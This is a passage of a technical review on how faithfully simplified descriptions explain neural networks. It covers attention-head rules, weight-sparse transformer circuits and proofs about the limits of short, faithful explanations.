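One of the leading directions in the queries and keys encoded whether the depth was odd or even, which is enough to find the matching bracket in some strings. After `( [ ]`, the model has to find the opening bracket at depth 1, and the only other opening bracket is at depth 2. After `( [ { } ]`, it again needs the bracket at depth 1, but `{` is at depth 3, which is also odd. A simplified version that has lost the finer differences between depths can confuse these two brackets. This fits the observed errors, which were usually an even number of positions from the target.

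The method drops the finer differences because it ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and even small variation can matter. Suppose odd and even depths are 6 units apart along one direction, while depths 1 and 3 are 0.6 units apart along another. Variation is measured by squared distance, so the first direction accounts for about 99% of the total. An analyst who keeps 99% of the variation would lose the difference between depths 1 and 3.

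A direction may not vary at all in the sample. For example, the training strings never went deeper than ten, so a direction that only separates greater depths would look useless. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unusual inputs in the sample might reduce some of these differences between the two models, but features that the original represents weakly could still be lost.

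The researchers found a similar gap in larger transformers that they trained on about 200,000 Java functions to predict the next character of code. They then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for an unfamiliar language. The researchers counted only characters that the original model had predicted correctly, so every disagreement was a mistake by the simplified version.

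The gap did not appear for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. In a third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the gap was small for longer commands and absent for a verb that the model had previously seen only on its own. All of these models were small, so the study shows that a simplification can fail on new inputs, but not how often this happens in large language models.

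### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to describe attention heads with readable rules. They first used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions in the model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these directions, called features, and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them. A feature might correspond to Canadian cities. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but this is subjective and can mislead.

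The researchers worked out rules from the head's weights instead. Let $d_q$ and $d_k$ be the directions of two input features, one at the current token and one at an earlier token, and let $u$ be the direction of the output feature that needs explaining. Two numbers describe how they interact:

$$\text{attention score}=d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,d_k,\qquad \text{value score}=d_k^\top W_V^\top u.$$

The first measures how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one, and the second measures whether the earlier token then raises or lowers the output. Rotating the queries and keys changes neither number, so the rules don't depend on the arbitrary axes.

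If the attention score and the value score are both high, the result is a skip-gram rule, such as "a Canadian city, then later 'speaks', promotes 'English'". If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the result is an absence rule, such as "'Montreal', then later 'speaks', suppresses 'English'". When skip-gram and absence rules compete, the outcome can depend on how often each pattern occurs, which gives a counting rule.

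The study applied this to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Its input dictionary has 24,576 features, so each output feature could involve about 600 million pairs. The program kept the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each, then ranked those 10,000 pairs. It predicted that an output feature would be active whenever any selected pair appeared.

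About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most of the features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. Some features needed far fewer. One feature that is active in sentences like "If that's his attitude, then" mostly follows a single rule, "'If', then later 'then'". But 100 rules is a long explanation for one feature. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2,048 output features for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. If every feature needed 100 rules, describing all the heads would take nearly 30 million rules.

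Skip-gram rules also miss exceptions. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", unless the address contains "twitter". The token "twitter" attracts more attention than "://" and has a slightly negative value score, so it suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Someone who read only the texts that activate the feature would probably never notice this exception, because those texts don't include it.

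The paper's figures for how common such exceptions are range from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of the features with skip-gram rules. To check that the exceptions matter, the researchers added copies of suppressing words to the start of texts that would normally activate a feature, and the activation fell further with each copy. They found only a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

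The test of the rules was also fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it, and a random text rarely resembles a web address with "twitter" in it. The researchers acknowledge that such a test will miss many false alarms. The rules predict only whether a feature is active, not how strongly, and they leave out the parts of the network between attention layers.

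### Training a network with few connections

Both of those studies began with a trained network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained new networks to be easier to understand. After each training step, their method keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during training, from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

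The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searches for a small part of the network, called a circuit, that can do the task alone. The program freezes everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the circuit must then reach a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

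A circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. Sizes are averaged over the 20 tasks using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large circuits than an ordinary average does. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary average of 505. By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code about equally well.

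Part of this reduction is automatic, because removing weights leaves fewer edges between any given set of neurons. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from an image network after training. The network's circuits then had far fewer weights, but at equal fidelity they had slightly more nodes (neurons and similar units), an increase of 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points from an average of 15% of all nodes. Removing weights from a finished network may therefore not bring the benefits of training it to be sparse.

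Gao and colleagues also examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit predicts whether one bracket or two should close at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and predicts two if the average is high. This suggests that it should fail on long nested lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure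 on new inputs is much stronger evidence for a description than agreement on familiar ones. However, the researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

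### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that a larger network with the same number of nonzero weights could make better predictions with smaller circuits. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because modern chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. More complex behaviour might need enormous circuits, or might have no simple description.

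One possible way to avoid this trade-off is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal vectors and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar test with a different signal had a weaker effect. The bridges make the sparse model a kind of surrogate for the dense one, so its fidelity needs checking too.

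### Small circuits that do something else

Gao and colleagues tested whether each circuit could do its task with the rest of the network frozen at its average values, and whether removing the circuit ruined the complete model's performance. They acknowledge that their circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, in which each discarded part can take any of its normal values instead of only its average.

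Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method on simple English stories, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of them did. The reduction in size therefore doesn't come only from counting edges.

Drori then searched for circuits that did a nonsensical task. The circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same phrase with a woman's name. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore build a circuit for a behaviour the original model had no reason to learn.

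Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit that picked the opposite gender to the second name would do just as well. The original model could not have been relying on that opposite-gender rule, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed on new inputs, as in the bracket experiment, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

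Parts of a circuit can also change their function once the rest of the network is removed. One node was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the circuit. The network's last normalisation step makes this distortion easier because it amplifies whatever signal is left. When Drori kept this amplification at its original level, the circuits became much larger and handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another.

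Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

A circuit can also be accurate but incomplete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. On their own, the circuits gave the predicted word about the same probability as the full model did, and deleting a circuit typically cut that probability to 12% of its original value. But for some prompts, much of the probability remained. This suggests that other parts of the network supported the same prediction, and an auditor who read only the circuit would miss them.

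In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who had seen similar problems suggested a harder test, because removing all the discarded parts at once can hide important ones whose effects cancel out. In this test, an adversary chooses which discarded parts to remove and which to leave running, and a circuit is accepted only if it still works under the worst choice. The adversary needs some limits, because it could otherwise exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

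## What can be proved about the loss

A better method might have avoided some of the losses in the earlier sections, but other losses are unavoidable whatever the method. The simplest proof of this only requires counting.

### Too few short rules

Ten yes/no features allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ different inputs. A classifier answers yes or no to each one, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible classifiers, a number with 309 digits. A short rule list might have three one-condition rules and a default answer. Each rule tests one of ten features for one of two values and gives one of two answers, which makes 40 possible rules. There are then at most $40^3\times2=128{,}000$ lists, so almost none of the possible classifiers has a list that matches it exactly.

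Approximate matches are nearly as scarce. Suppose we choose a classifier at random by tossing a fair coin for each input. Any particular list will agree with about half of its answers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of heads in a series of tosses can stray from a half, and here it gives

$$\Pr\left[\text{agreement}\ge\tfrac12+t\right]\le e^{-2t^2\times1024}.$$

For 59% agreement, $t$ is 0.09 and the probability is about six in 100 million. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the 128,000 lists reaches 59% is at most the sum of their separate chances, or 0.8%. So for more than 99% of classifiers, even the best of these lists agrees less than 59% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

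Allowing longer lists hardly helps. A list of one-condition rules never needs to test the same feature twice, so there are fewer than 8 trillion different lists of any length. With that count, the same calculation gives a limit of 63% instead of 59%.

The counting argument proves that most possible classifiers have no short description, but it doesn't prove this about the classifiers people train. Trained models are not random. A useful model relies on similarities between applicants, whereas a random classifier's answer for one applicant doesn't help predict its answer for a similar one. Some of the surrogates described earlier agreed with real models on 80% or 90% of cases. The Rashomon-set argument doesn't settle whether trained models have short descriptions, because it concerns accuracy, not fidelity.

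### Length without a fixed format

The count also depends on the format, since a classifier with no short rule list might have a short description of another kind. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem. For a function $f$, it is written $K(f)$ and is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other.

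Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove that an explanation $g$ much simpler than the model $f$ must differ from it somewhere:

$$K(g)<K(f)-c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)\neq g(x)\ \text{ for some input }x.$$

Here $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language. If $g$ and $f$ agreed on every input, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$. The shortest program for $f$ would then be no longer than the one for $g$, which contradicts the assumption.

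A large model does not necessarily have a high Kolmogorov complexity. A network with a billion weights might have learned to reject any applicant whose debt exceeds half their income, and one sentence would then describe it perfectly. But no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function, so an analyst who fails to find a short description usually can't tell whether one exists.

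The theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input. If a model follows a simple rule except for one applicant in a billion, an explanation that omits the exception is unfaithful, but few people would care.

For randomly chosen yes/no classifiers, Rao proves a stronger result by repeating the counting argument with programs in place of rule lists. With high probability, every sufficiently short explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% as long as a complete table of answers. Rao claims the result for explanations almost as long as the table, but that is false, because an explanation that stored the right answers for 60% of the inputs and answered "no" to the rest would be wrong on only about 20% of all inputs.

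Program length is also a poor guide to what people can read. Suppose a light is on when an odd number of ten switches are up. A one-line program computes this, but a threshold tree needs 1,024 leaves because every leaf has to fix the position of all ten switches. None of the three-rule lists does better than chance. A short program can also be so dense that nobody understands it. A model with low Kolmogorov complexity can therefore still be hard to explain, although high complexity does rule out a short, perfectly faithful explanation in any format.

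### Why many features are expensive

For models with numerical outputs, Rao relates the length of an explanation to the number of features. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs. We can cut the inputs into a grid and store one output for each cell. Keeping every error within 0.1 takes 64 cells with two features and about a trillion with ten.

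These figures show that a grid of that size is enough, but not that every model needs one. Rao also claims that explanations of all such functions must grow in this way, but a function that always returns 5 is a counterexample, since a single number explains it.

Another counting argument shows that some functions need very long explanations. We can divide each feature's range into four parts and put a bump 0.125 high in the middle of every resulting cell, pointing either up or down. Any two different patterns of bumps are 0.25 apart somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each pattern therefore needs its own explanation, and most patterns take about one bit per cell, which is 16 bits for two features and about a million for ten. When a model has few features, even the worst case has a fairly short description.

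A simple explanation can lose much less accuracy when it only has to explain a single case. In the example above, the model's prediction for one applicant is also correct to within 0.1 for every applicant less than 0.1 away. But the applicant can't learn from this one number which features mattered.

### Complex tasks and complete faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang extend this kind of reasoning to language models and image generators, which can give different outputs for the same input. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful.

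Let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the AI gives to output $y$ for input $x$. If $y$ is the right output, $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ measures the AI's surprise in bits, which is low when the AI performs well. The complexity $C(y\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. An explanation $e_x$ is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate all the AI's output probabilities for $x$, as precisely as anyone wants. With $|e_x|$ characters of at most $L$ bits each, and averaging over the inputs and right outputs in the environment, the theorem states that

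$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X|+2\log(L|e_X|+1)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[C(Y\mid X)\big]+c.$$

The AI's average surprise plus the length of a completely faithful explanation must be at least about as large as the complexity of the environment. The constant $c$ does not depend on the AI.

This holds because a faithful explanation helps compress the right answer. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to give likely answers short codes. Encoding the right answer then takes about $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the answer, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

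For example, suppose the right answer to a typical question has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI's surprise is 2,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs nearly 8,000 bits, or about 1,100 characters of plain English.

Randomness in the environment doesn't force explanations to be long. A sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible AI has a surprise of 1,000 bits, and "all sequences are equally likely" explains that AI completely. The explanation only has to include the part of the complexity that the AI has learned to predict.

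The guarantee is weaker than the four conditions imply. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so $C(y\mid x)$ is never much larger than the answer. The inequality therefore can't require an explanation much longer than the answer. The minimum length is at most about 500 words for a 500-word reply, and almost zero for a yes/no credit decision. The bound matters more for image generators, whose outputs can contain millions of bits.

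Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation, though a useless one. They estimate that a person reading English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights, which is small by current standards, would take four years to read. The shortest faithful explanation could be any length from a page of text to the full code and weights. Treating thousands of questions as one long input would give a stronger lower limit for explanations of the whole system, but they acknowledge that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment.

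Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful, and that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao similarly concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error together. This advice may well be sensible, but the proofs give regulators little help in deciding how much error to allow. Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't apply to an explanation that gets every probability right to three decimal places. They leave limits on nearly faithful explanations to future work.

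### When a tree of fixed depth is enough

Trees are a narrower format than programs, and here the theory gives more precise answers. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how deep a tree must be to imitate a yes/no target, which could be a complex model. They fix the tests that the tree may use, such as single-feature thresholds, and consider every possible distribution of cases. If the tests are not too flexible (thresholds and straight lines both qualify), exactly one of these statements is true:

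- For some distributions, no tree can come arbitrarily close to the target.
- Trees can come as close as we like, but no limit on their depth, even one that depends on the fidelity required, holds for every distribution.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of fidelity short of perfection.

The theorem rules out targets for which the necessary depth rises slowly as the required fidelity increases. If any depth limit that rises with the required fidelity holds for all distributions, then so does a fixed limit.

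The diagonal boundary from the earlier sections can fall under any of the three, depending on the tests and the cases.

| Tests allowed | Where cases can lie | Depth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on $x$ only | anywhere in the square | no tree works |
| Thresholds on $x$ and on $y$ | anywhere in the square | no limit |
| Thresholds on $x$ and on $y$ | only where $x+y$ is below 0.9 or above 1.1 | 4 tests |
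| Any straight line | anywhere in the square | 1 test |

Thresholds on $x$ fail because they cannot separate two cases with the same $x$ on opposite sides of the line. With thresholds on both features, ten leaves misclassified only 5% of the square when cases were spread evenly. But suppose there are 1,000 pairs of cases along the line, and the two cases in each pair have the same $x$, with one just above the line and the other just below it. A threshold on $y$ can separate at most one pair, and a threshold on $x$ separates none. A ten-leaf tree has nine thresholds, so it gets at least 991 of the 2,000 cases wrong. If no cases are near the line, the same ten-leaf staircase makes no mistakes.

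Bressan and colleagues illustrate this with a disk and tests that can use any straight line. The depth needed has no limit if cases can lie arbitrarily close to the disk's edge. If a gap separates the cases inside from those outside, a polygon drawn in the gap is enough. Eight sides are enough if the gap is a tenth as wide as the disk's radius.

The proof shows why there is no intermediate outcome. Suppose that, for every distribution, some tree of depth $d$ beats guessing by at least a certain margin. Then, by a theorem from game theory, for any finite set of cases, some random mixture of these trees is right more often than not on every case. If we draw enough trees from the mixture and let them vote, the majority is right on every case. The number of trees depends on the margin and the kind of test, but not on the fidelity we want. We can merge the voters into one tree by attaching a copy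 of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on. If no such $d$ exists, Bressan and colleagues combine the hardest distributions into one for which no fixed depth is enough.

A fixed depth can still be much too large for a reader, since merging 100 trees of depth 3 gives a tree of depth 300. Like the bounds on the price of explainability, the theorem covers the worst case, so an analyst whose cases stay away from the boundary may find a small tree even when no general limit exists.

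Bressan and colleagues prove that the same three possibilities apply to many other measures of size. If size is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, every model that runs on a computer has a perfect explanation of fixed length, which is its own program. Trees can fail, or grow without limit, because they restrict the form of an explanation as well as its length.

### Explaining only some of the cases

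If no short rule list suits every case, a lender or hospital can use one for the cases it does suit. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule list that decides some cases and passes the rest to a black-box model. Because the list itself makes the decisions in the cases it covers, its explanations of them are perfectly faithful, and any loss is in accuracy.

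In one example, three rules classify breast lumps on mammograms. One predicts that a lump is benign if it is round and has a clearly defined margin. The rules cover 63% of the test cases. A neural network decides the other 37%, and the only explanation for those is that none of the rules applied. The combination is right 79% of the time, which is less than one percentage point from the network's accuracy on its own.

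Frost and colleagues prove that if some list of $k$ rules covers a share $c$ of the training cases and is wrong on a share $b$ of those it covers, a simple greedy method finds a list with at most $4k$ rules, coverage of at least $c/2$ and an error rate of at most $4b$. For example, if a list of three rules has 60% coverage and 2% errors, the method is guaranteed to find one with at most 12 rules, at least 30% coverage and at most 8% errors.

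The greedy method picks the rule with the lowest error rate among those that would add at least 5% of all cases, and repeats this until it has covered 30%. Until then, the cases that the ideal list covers and the new list does not make up more than 30% of all cases. The three ideal rules divide these cases among them. Any ideal rules whose share is less than 5% of all cases account for less than 15% together, so the others cover more than 15%. The ideal list's mistakes amount to 1.2% of all cases, so at least one of these other rules has an error rate below 8%, and the method's choice is at least as good. Since every chosen rule adds at least 5%, the method stops after six rules at most.

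The guarantee counts rules rather than conditions, so it understates how much longer the explanation can get. The proof works only if the ideal rules don't overlap, so the third rule becomes "the third condition holds and the first two do not". The method must therefore consider rules with up to three conditions, and its six rules could contain 18 conditions, compared with three in the ideal list.

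*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) applies the idea to trees. Its simplest method is to train an ordinary tree and then decide, leaf by leaf, whether to hand the leaf's cases to the black box. Suppose a leaf has 100 cases, of which the tree gets 20 wrong and the black box gets 8 wrong. If each unexplained case counts as 0.05 errors, handing them over gives a total of $8 + 100 \times 0.05 = 13$, which is less than 20, so the cases go to the black box.

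This method grows the tree without using the black box. Schwartz and colleagues prove that a better tree can reduce the error by at most about 12.5 percentage points, provided that the black box is about equally accurate everywhere and the ordinary tree is close to the best of its kind. On 15 real datasets, the simple method and two more elaborate ones had average error rates within 0.6 points of one another. Differences reached 10.9 points on a few small datasets, but no method was consistently better.

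### Do complex formulas need more detailed descriptions?

The theorems on program length suggest that a more complex model should need a longer faithful explanation, at least in the worst case. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tested something similar on formulas that symbolic regression had found for five datasets. A language model described each formula in words, and a second copy of the model tried to recover the formula from the description alone. A description passed if the outputs of the original and recovered formulas differed by no more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation on each of 200 random inputs. If it failed, the first copy tried again at a higher level of detail. The five levels ran from a single overall trend to a full account of every term.

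Descriptions passed in 84% of 250 runs, and most of the passing runs needed only the second level of detail. Formulas with more parts tended to need more detail, but the correlation was just 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation in level. On four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts to describe the same formula than between different formulas.

This is weak evidence about how length and complexity are related. The formulas were all small, with 3 to 17 parts (variables, numbers and operations). Runs that never passed have no required level, and they were most common on the dataset with the largest formulas, so the correlation may understate the relationship. The levels may also be a poor measure of detail. The second level requires only the terms and the direction of each effect, which isn't enough to recover a formula's coefficients, so many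 of those descriptions presumably included the numbers anyway. Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test whether people understood any of the descriptions.

Whether a formula passed the test also had little to do with how well it fit the data. On one dataset, the formulas explained only 12–30% of the variation in the outcome, yet 90% of the runs produced a faithful description.
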